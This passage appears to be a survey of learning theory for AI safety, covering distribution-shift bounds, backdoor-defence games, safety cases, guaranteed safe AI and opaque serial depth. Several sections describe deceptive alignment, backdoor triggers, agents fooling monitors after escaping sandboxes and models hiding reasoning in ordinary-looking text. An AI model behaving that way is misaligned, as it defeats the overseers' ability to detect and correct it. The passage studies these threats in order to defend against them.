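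Estimating Δ requires no labels. The developer mixes messages from both groups and trains a classifier to tell which group each message came from. If the best classifier gets 42.5% of each group wrong, Δ is 2 × (1 − 0.425 − 0.425) = 0.30. If it separates the groups perfectly, Δ is 2 and the bound is vacuous. The classifier must come from the class of functions that mark the inputs on which two models in H disagree. Finding the best one is computationally intractable for most useful classes. If an ordinary trained classifier misses the best way to separate the groups, the estimate of Δ is too low and the guarantee no longer holds.

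Ben-David and colleagues estimated the distance between Amazon reviews of different types of product, and trained linear models to decide whether a review was positive. Models trained on one type of product made more errors on clothing reviews when the estimated distance between the two types was larger. But for books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above 50 percentage points, so the error bound would have been too large to be useful.

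The full theorem also adds a margin for estimating Δ from a sample. With v for the VC dimension of H and m unlabelled examples from each distribution, it is

4 × √( (2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

The linear models had a VC dimension of 1,601, and each product type had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews. With 5,000 reviews and 95% confidence, the margin is about 970 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 420 million reviews for each product type. Ben-David and colleagues left the margin out and presented their curves as showing the shape of the error, not its size.

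Estimating J requires labels from the target, so a larger sample would not help. For product reviews, J is probably small, since "excellent" is praise for both a book and a coat. For the message filter, J could be large if the new users have adopted a harmless phrase as code for a drug. No single model can label the phrase correctly for both groups, and unlabelled messages do not show that the correct label has changed.

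Labelling some of the new inputs avoids the problem. The test-set bound from Zhu and colleagues also holds when the fresh labelled sample comes from a new distribution, and it has no terms for divergence or joint error. With 10,000 labelled messages from the new users, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.2 points instead of the 16 in the example. The newly labelled data can also replace the old data in training. For the same linear models and a fairly large distance between the domains, Ben-David and colleagues' theory implies that it is better to ignore the old data once there are about 3,130 labelled examples from the new domain.

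Each change in the inputs requires new labels. Zhu and colleagues exclude settings such as live online tools, whose behaviour may change between training and use. Developers can reduce the mismatch between training and use by continuing to train a model while people use it, but AISI notes that this gives only an average-case bound, so individual errors can still occur.

### Learners that can decline

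Even if nobody can label the new inputs, a learner might still detect when its guarantee no longer applies. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) give the learner labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from the new distribution. The learner must either decline, or accept and return a model. The probability that it accepts and returns a model whose error on the new inputs exceeds ε must be at most δ. If the new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, it must accept with probability at least 1 − δ, which rules out a learner that always declines.

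The definition makes no assumption about the new inputs. The number of samples needed to check directly whether two distributions are the same can grow exponentially with the number of input variables. The learner avoids this by testing only for differences that could matter for its class of models.

One method identifies the inputs whose labels are uncertain. Suppose the inputs are points in a plane, the correct labels change across a straight line through the origin, and the training examples determine the line's angle to within one degree. Only points in two narrow wedges around the line have uncertain labels. The learner counts the new inputs in the wedges and accepts if there are few enough. If the boundary need not pass through the origin, nearly all the training examples may be on one side of it, so this method can need exponentially many examples.

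In the other method, the learner averages every product of up to k input variables over the new inputs. With 100 variables and k = 4, there are about 4.6 million such averages. If any average is too far from its value on the training distribution, the learner declines. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the label.

This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on the averages of products of input coordinates. If those averages are the same for the training inputs and the new ones, two polynomials that are close on the training inputs are also close on the new ones. The proof also requires every model in the class to lie between two polynomials that are close together on the training distribution.

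The table shows how much time different classes need, leaving out constants and smaller factors, where d is the number of input variables. The neural network row is from *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025), which bounds the error in a numerical prediction instead of a yes/no label.

| Class of models | Training inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|
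| Linear boundary through the origin | Bell-shaped or similar | A power of d/ε |
| Any linear boundary, perfect labels | Normal distribution | d^(log 1/ε) |
| Decision trees with s leaves | Random bits | d^(log(s/ε)) |
| Regions bounded by ℓ linear boundaries | Normal distribution or random bits | d^(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Networks with one hidden layer of smooth units | Limited range, plus a condition on rare inputs | A power of d and 1/ε |
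| Convex regions | Normal distribution | At least exponential in d |

The last row shows that certifying a model on new inputs can be harder than learning it, since learning a convex region on a single distribution takes time exponential only in about √d. Running time also grows quickly with network depth. For one broad family of networks, Chandrasekaran and colleagues' running time includes a factor of about 2 to the power k√k × 2^(t−1) / ε, where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer and t is the depth. With only 10 units, two hidden layers (t = 3) and an ε of 0.1, this factor is about 2^1,265. None of these results covers a language model.

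Klivans and colleagues prove that when no model in the class fits the real labels perfectly, the error guarantee must include a term proportional to the best joint error J. The guarantee for a learner that can decline therefore protects against the new code word no better than the older bound does.

The learner may also decline too often, because the definition guarantees acceptance only when the training and test distributions are identical, and in practice inputs nearly always change a little. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a tolerant version, which must also accept small changes, and shows that a weaker condition on the polynomials is enough to achieve this. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) suggests why tolerance is difficult. Under its definition of error, a learner that sees only training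 examples with the label 1 can accept only if every function in its class has nearly the same average on both distributions. The learner therefore has to detect any difference that the class can express.

Declining all the new inputs is drastic if only a few are unfamiliar. In an older framework called PQ learning, the model abstains on individual inputs. The learner returns a model and a region in which to trust it. The region must leave out few training inputs, and the model must make few errors on new inputs inside it. Klivans and colleagues show that any method for PQ learning also gives a learner that can decline the new inputs as a whole. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a result in the other direction. If a learner often declines, the new inputs must differ somehow from the training inputs, and the proof uses this difference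 to build a test that can tell the two apart.

A message filter that abstains on unfamiliar messages could pass them to a person. AISI points out that when a model abstains during training, developers lose its responses to the inputs that are hard for it. AISI lists as an open problem how to let a model abstain while still guaranteeing that its overseer learns as much as possible.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

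Comparing distributions does not protect against a backdoor, a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger. The trigger may be so rare that no test or average reveals it. Limits on data poisoning cover backdoors that enter through corrupted training examples, but someone with access to the finished model can also insert one by changing the parameters directly.

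Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define when defence is possible in terms of a game. It is about a class of models that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and an original model f from the class.
2. The trigger is then drawn at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from D.
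4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must decide which it is.

The attacker knows the defender's method. The defender can read all the model's parameters and run it on more inputs from D, and would win half the time by guessing. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

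The random choice of trigger is the most important assumption. If the attacker could choose both models after seeing the trigger, either model could be described as the other with a few answers changed, and the defender could not tell which was the original. The assumption is unrealistic in some cases, since a real attacker may prefer to choose the trigger, such as an odd phrase that ordinary users never type.

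Christiano and colleagues prove that without limits on computing time, the highest possible confidence is about

1 − constant × v × ε

or one half, if that is larger. Here v is again the VC dimension, so the class can label some set of v inputs in every possible way. If the original model labels this set at random, the attacker can change the label of the trigger alone, and the result looks like any other random labelling. This changes a share 1/v of the set, so defence becomes impossible when ε is around 1/v.

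When ε is much smaller, the defender can use the suspect model's labels to predict the original model's label for the input in question. Suppose v is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender draws about 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the suspect model and applies a learning method to make the prediction. The sample has at most a 20% chance of including an altered input. If it includes none, its labels match the original model's, and the prediction is wrong for at most 0.5% of random inputs on average. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most of the predictions differ from the suspect model's label. The proof shows that, with enough repetitions, the defender wins with a probability of about 98.5%.

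For large networks, this guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers. If the VC dimension is a billion, the trigger's probability ε has to be well below one in a billion. Three million tests without a failure rule out failures more common than one in a million, provided that the testers would recognise them. Neither the theorem nor the tests give any assurance about rates between these two.

### Efficient defence

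The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time, but if the class has an efficient PAC learner, the defender can use that instead. The defender can win with 95% probability by training each new model to a true error of about 0.4%, with about a 0.4% chance that training fails, and taking a vote as before. So efficient learnability implies efficient defence, as long as ε is small enough that the training samples usually miss the altered inputs.

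The reverse is not true, because some classes are easier to defend than to learn. Christiano and colleagues' most natural example is a decision tree whose inputs are random bits. Each question halves the share of inputs that follow a given path, so a leaf 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million. A tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most 0.1% of inputs to leaves at least that deep. The defender only has to run the tree once and raise an alarm if the input reaches such a leaf.

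To see why this works, suppose the backdoored tree differs from the original on at most one input in a trillion. The two trees give different answers on the trigger, so they also differ on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. If the two leaves are a and b questions deep, these inputs make up at least 2^(−(a + b)) of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 40. The trigger is random, so the original tree almost always handles it in fewer than 20 questions, and the backdoored tree then needs more than 20.

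Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it looks at how the model reached its answer. For more general logical formulas, a defence might similarly look for gates that receive unusual combinations of inputs. However, they describe a formula with a backdoor on a single input where, even on that input, every gate receives only combinations that are common on random inputs. Rewriting the formula would expose the unusual step, so a defence may need to simplify the model before inspecting it.

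Under standard cryptographic assumptions, programs in sufficiently general classes can contain planted behaviours that no efficient test can find, even with access to the full program.

### Does ordinary training hide behaviour this well?

The cryptographic result matters most to someone who receives a model from an untrusted supplier, because the supplier could have deliberately hidden a behaviour in it. It is less clearly relevant to a company that trains its own models. The worry in that case is deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate when it detects signs that it is in training and to behave differently otherwise. Christiano and colleagues use backdoors as an analogy for this. The original model corresponds to a fully cooperative one, and the trigger corresponds to an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating.

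They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of hidden behaviour in their cryptographic proof. This is plausible, since the proof depends on someone deliberately disguising a program. But they consider it much more plausible that a trained network is obscure in an informal sense, because researchers already find ordinary networks hard to reverse-engineer. For example, ARC's researchers still have no competitive estimate of the accuracy of a 432-parameter network, although nobody designed it to resist analysis. This is evidence that such networks are hard to inspect, but it doesn't show that they contain hidden behaviour.

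The analogy to deceptive alignment is also imperfect, which weakens the positive results. In the game, the trigger is random, and the defence based on learning relies on that randomness to predict the original model's answer. In deceptive alignment, the inputs that cause bad behaviour depend on the training data and the network's design. If learning produced the deceptive behaviour, a defender who trains new models in a similar way may reproduce it. The vote would then match the deceptive model's answer, and the defence would not detect the bad behaviour.

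A mechanistic defence could avoid this difficulty by finding the part of the network that detects training. Christiano and colleagues expect such a method to carry over better to deceptive alignment. However, they have few examples of mechanistic defences, and the one for decision trees depends on a simple structure that neural networks lack.

The defender in the game also lacks the training record that ARC's plan for heuristic estimates relies on. In the cryptographic proof, someone who knew a secret used to build the backdoored program could easily find the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a training record might help in a similar way. They propose studying games in which the defender receives such information, but have not proved that it would make defence efficient.

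## From a bound to a safety or security claim

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it will cause serious harm, and a bound on error can be only one step in answering that. Engineers in safety-critical industries set out the whole argument in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and presents safety cases as one way to do so.

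### What a safety case adds to a bound

Suppose a company wants to claim that its message filter stops nearly all requests for help with weapons. It collects 30,000 dangerous messages, people label them, and the filter agrees with every label. By the 3/n rule, the company can say with 95% confidence that the filter disagrees with the labellers on at most 1 in 10,000 such messages.

The bound supports the company's claim about dangerous messages only if the labels are correct. If the labellers mistake 1% of dangerous messages for harmless ones, a filter that agrees with them lets those messages through. The limit on the share of dangerous messages that get through then rises about a hundredfold, to 1.01%, and testing more messages would not reduce it. A failure rate also counts a vague hint and a complete recipe as one failure each. AISI asks whether theory could limit the severity of a system's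 mistakes as well as their number. Its examples range from a typo in a hospital discharge note to a recommended dose 100 times too high.

The tested messages also have to match the ones people send. Suppose the labels are perfect, but 0.1% of the dangerous messages in use are in a language that the test left out. The filter might miss all of them, so the limit rises from 0.01% to 0.11%. In both examples the statistical margin is the smallest part of the total, so a tighter bound would barely change the claim.

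### Errors over many actions

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, may take thousands of actions in one job. If each fails independently with probability ε, the chance of at least one failure in n actions is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 per action, the chance of at least one failure is about 9.5% over 1,000 actions and 63% over 10,000. To keep the risk of a failure during a 1,000-action job below 1%, the rate per action can be at most about 1 in 100,000. Supporting that rate with tests would take about 300,000 actions without a failure.

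Independence makes little difference to this upper limit. Adding up the 1,000 failure rates gives 10%, and that sum is valid however the failures are related. It matters more that the rate holds in the situations the agent actually reaches. If testers measured it in situations that people had set up, one unusual action could take the agent into a situation they never tested, and every later action might fail.

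When a safety case multiplies failure probabilities, the result depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues describe fault trees, a standard engineering method in which two redundant components that each fail once in n uses fail together once in n² uses, provided their failures are independent. Suppose a sandbox, which isolates an agent from other computers, and a monitor each fail on one escape attempt in 1,000. Multiplying gives one undetected escape in a million attempts. But if an agent that breaks the sandbox also fools the monitor half the time, the figure is one in 2,000. Testing the two components separately would not reveal this dependence.

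A safety case that relies on several bounds must also combine their confidence levels. If it relies on 20 independent bounds, each with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 64%. Raising each bound to 99.75% confidence gives at least 95% confidence that all of them hold. For bounds based on tests without failures, this only requires twice as many tests to get the same bounds.

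### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose guaranteed safe AI, which would put as much of the safety case as possible into mathematics. A safety specification defines which effects on the world are acceptable, and a world model describes what effects the system's outputs will have. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. Without a world model, a verifier can check only relations between inputs and outputs, such as whether a reply contains a banned word, and not whether the reply leads to someone getting hurt.

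One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification rules out sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen, and the world model relates molecular structures to disease. An AI system proposes sequences, and the verifier must show that the risk from each is below a conservative limit. Because the verifier checks the network's output, no one has to interpret the network or prove anything about its internal mechanism, but the world model has to be right. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model may be simpler than a network that acts well in that world, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

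"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, which means having no world model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A trained simulator whose workings nobody can interpret is at level 1, a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model proved to follow from physical laws is at level 4. By this ranking, the GAN that stood in for an aircraft's camera in the taxiing proof is at level 1. Specifications are ranked from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. A rule written in ordinary language and interpreted by another AI system is only at level 2.

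Harm is hard to define formally, so developers may use a proxy that is easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it when a system optimises for the proxy. The specification for a powerful planner may therefore need to be very accurate.

They distinguish their aim from that of learning theory, which they say typically concerns narrow performance measures. This is a fair description of the compression bounds, which limit next-token loss or the share of mathematics problems answered wrongly. The proposal also needs the error rate of a learned world model, which learning theory could provide. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe in that model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, this lower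 bound is about 90.5%, even if the proof is perfect.

An average error rate may not be enough here, because the AI system chooses the actions. A system that searches for plans the verifier will accept may find the rare cases where the world model wrongly predicts that a harmful plan is safe. The bound on ε has to hold for the plans this search finds, which are not a random sample.

### Bounding harm with many theories

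A single learned world model may give high probability to a wrong prediction in a new situation. An alternative is to keep many theories of the world and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each as data arrive. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a guardrail that uses these probabilities to calculate an upper bound on the probability of harm before an agent acts, and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

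Bengio and colleagues search for theories that are still plausible and predict a lot of harm, because averaging over the theories would not be cautious enough. Suppose one theory has a 98% probability and predicts no harm from an action, while another has a 2% probability and predicts a 50% chance of harm. The average chance of harm is 1%, but if the second theory is true, the real chance is 50%.

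The program needs a cutoff below which it can ignore a theory. Suppose the true theory is on the list and starts with probability p. When the data come from that theory, the expected value of 1 divided by its current probability never rises from one observation to the next. A positive quantity with this property has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with confidence 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ × p, and

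true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory with probability at least δ × p

If p is 10% and δ is 5%, the cutoff is 0.5%. The theory with a 2% probability is above it, so the limit is 50% and the program blocks the action. The observations don't have to be independent, which matters for an agent whose actions affect what it sees next.

The main weakness is p. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe and its starting probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the cutoff is so low that the program may have to consider absurd theories, some of which predict disaster from any action. The guardrail could then block every action, which is safe but useless. If no theory on the list is true, the guarantee no longer holds. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that exact Bayesian inference is typically intractable, and suggest training neural networks to approximate it. The guarantee then also requires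 a bound on the approximation error.

### Objections to proofs about the world

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs about the physical world rest on models that nobody has proved. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, pointing out that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not provide. Someone has to measure those facts, and the measurements may be wrong or incomplete.

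Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. They also argue that an AI system that could carry out complicated dangerous plans would need accurate predictions, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a model can be good enough for an attacker to find one plan that works without being right about every plan a verifier approves, as verification requires.

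Dalrymple and colleagues' most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is correct and useful, since a regulator can challenge an assumption only if someone has written it down. But it does not show that the remaining uncertainty is small. The proposal is most convincing for narrow systems, where only a small part of the world is relevant, such as software that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. For other systems, they suggest watching for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to a trustworthy backup if they appear, or approving the system for only a limited time.

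*The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that AI safety faces mathematical barriers. One of its arguments is that the safe settings of a network's parameters have a total volume of zero, so training would almost never find one. This holds if safety requires an exact value, just as a random number between 0 and 1 is almost never exactly one half, but not if the specification allows a tolerance. It also fails for a network that picks the answer with the highest score. If no scores tie, a small enough change to the parameters leaves all its answers to a finite set of inputs unchanged, so any safe setting is surrounded by other safe settings and their total volume is above zero.

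It also argues that verifying safety is coNP-complete, a worst-case hardness result like those on finding circuits. Under the same conjecture, no efficient verifier exists for arbitrary networks, but developers can choose designs that are easier to verify, or check each output separately as in the DNA example. This is a good reason not to expect one tool that can certify every model, but it does not show that a particular safe system is impossible.

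### A limit on unwritten reasoning

A claim about what a network can compute can be made without a model of the outside world. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text, called a chain of thought, for signs of dangerous behaviour. Monitoring would be more reliable if a model had to write down any long piece of reasoning. A transformer passes information upwards through its layers and can only return a result from the last layer to the first by writing a token. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps it can perform without writing anything.

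Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this argument precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation between two points that people can read, such as tokens. They measure this length in simple operations on at most two numbers, to avoid disputes about what counts as a layer. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one. For example, adding four numbers counts as two operations, because a computer can add two pairs at once and then add the results.

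For example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output has a depth of at most 9. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies max(0, z), which takes 2 steps. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies max(0, z) again, which takes 4 steps, and the output takes 3 more. The depth is defined as that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper limit.

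Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated limits for Google's open Gemma 3 models, from 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the larger limit. The table compares other designs, where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the number of activations per token at each layer.

| Design | What people cannot read | Opaque serial depth grows with |
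|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Activations while it produces one token | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | Also a state carried from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent reasoning, which feeds activations back in place of tokens | All reasoning between the prompt and the answer | Number of reasoning steps × L × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory kept between queries | Also everything stored earlier | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

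If a model with the depth of the largest Gemma 3 took 1,000 latent reasoning steps, its limit would be over 11 million. For a standard transformer, the limit is a worst-case guarantee that holds for any parameters, and developers can calculate it before training.

A safety case would also need to show that the dangerous reasoning takes more steps than the limit, which nobody has done. Under widely believed conjectures, complexity theory implies that the depth needed for some planning problems grows faster than the logarithm of the problem's size, but not that planning a particular act of sabotage takes more than 11,662 steps. The text must also reveal the reasoning, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer can in theory hide a computation undetectably in ordinary-looking text. They have no formal definition of what makes a token readable.

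Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a definition based on how the model was built. Tokens count as readable if the model first learned them by imitating material that people can understand, and if developers have neither added unreadable tokens nor changed the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. For a standard transformer, their depth is roughly

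L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

With 80 layers, 8,192 activations per token and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 6,880. Running the same layers twice for each token would double it to 13,760. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. The measure does not rise if training garbles a model's reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues chose this so that developers can calculate the depth in advance, but it means a low depth does not guarantee legible reasoning.

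OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a test case for how much limiting a model's depth helps keep its chain of thought monitorable. Sheffield and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 system card, its safety report on the model, as evidence that Astra's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable than those of earlier OpenAI models. Yet OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues respond that the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. They consider greater depth a plausible contributor but say the cause is unclear.

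If depth was the cause, a modest increase was enough to make monitoring much harder. If the cause was something else, developers could not have foreseen the problem from the depth limit. Either way, a developer who relies on the chain of thought has to measure how well monitors can read it as well as calculate the depth.

### Who asks for such evidence

AISI wants guarantees for agents that can run on the hardware used for the largest models, whereas some existing theory concerns idealised learners that no computer could run. AISI also asks whether anyone can prove a limit on how fast a model forgets its safety constraints as developers keep fine-tuning it. Another British body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop world models, specifications and verifiers of the kind he and his colleagues describe.

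Developers have started to ask for safety cases too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring.

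The guidelines also set rules for who decides. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run, and training pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert. These reviews could catch a mistaken assumption that no calculation would reveal, though they depend on the reviewers' judgement.

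By November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes OpenAI had introduced. It describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. It also reports that OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their sandboxes. These measures are tests, barriers and reviews, not bounds from learning theory. The layers protect much better if they fail independently, so the most useful number for such a safety case would be how often the monitor misses an agent that has already escaped.

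The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A depth limit is relevant to the last question because it restricts how much a model could plan without writing anything down.

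A later proposal from OpenAI uses a quantity that learning theory bounds. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company wants shared limits on AI capabilities, based on perplexity and other evaluations, with the criteria for passing the first limit focused on monitorability. Perplexity is 2 raised to the next-token loss in bits, so a loss of 4 bits is a perplexity of 16.

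Such a limit caps capability, so enforcing it requires evidence that a model's loss is no lower than some value, which has to come from measuring the loss on fresh text. Compression bounds would not help, because they prove only that the loss is no higher than some value. InfoCom also reports that, according to Pachocki, perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still become more dangerous by reasoning for longer.
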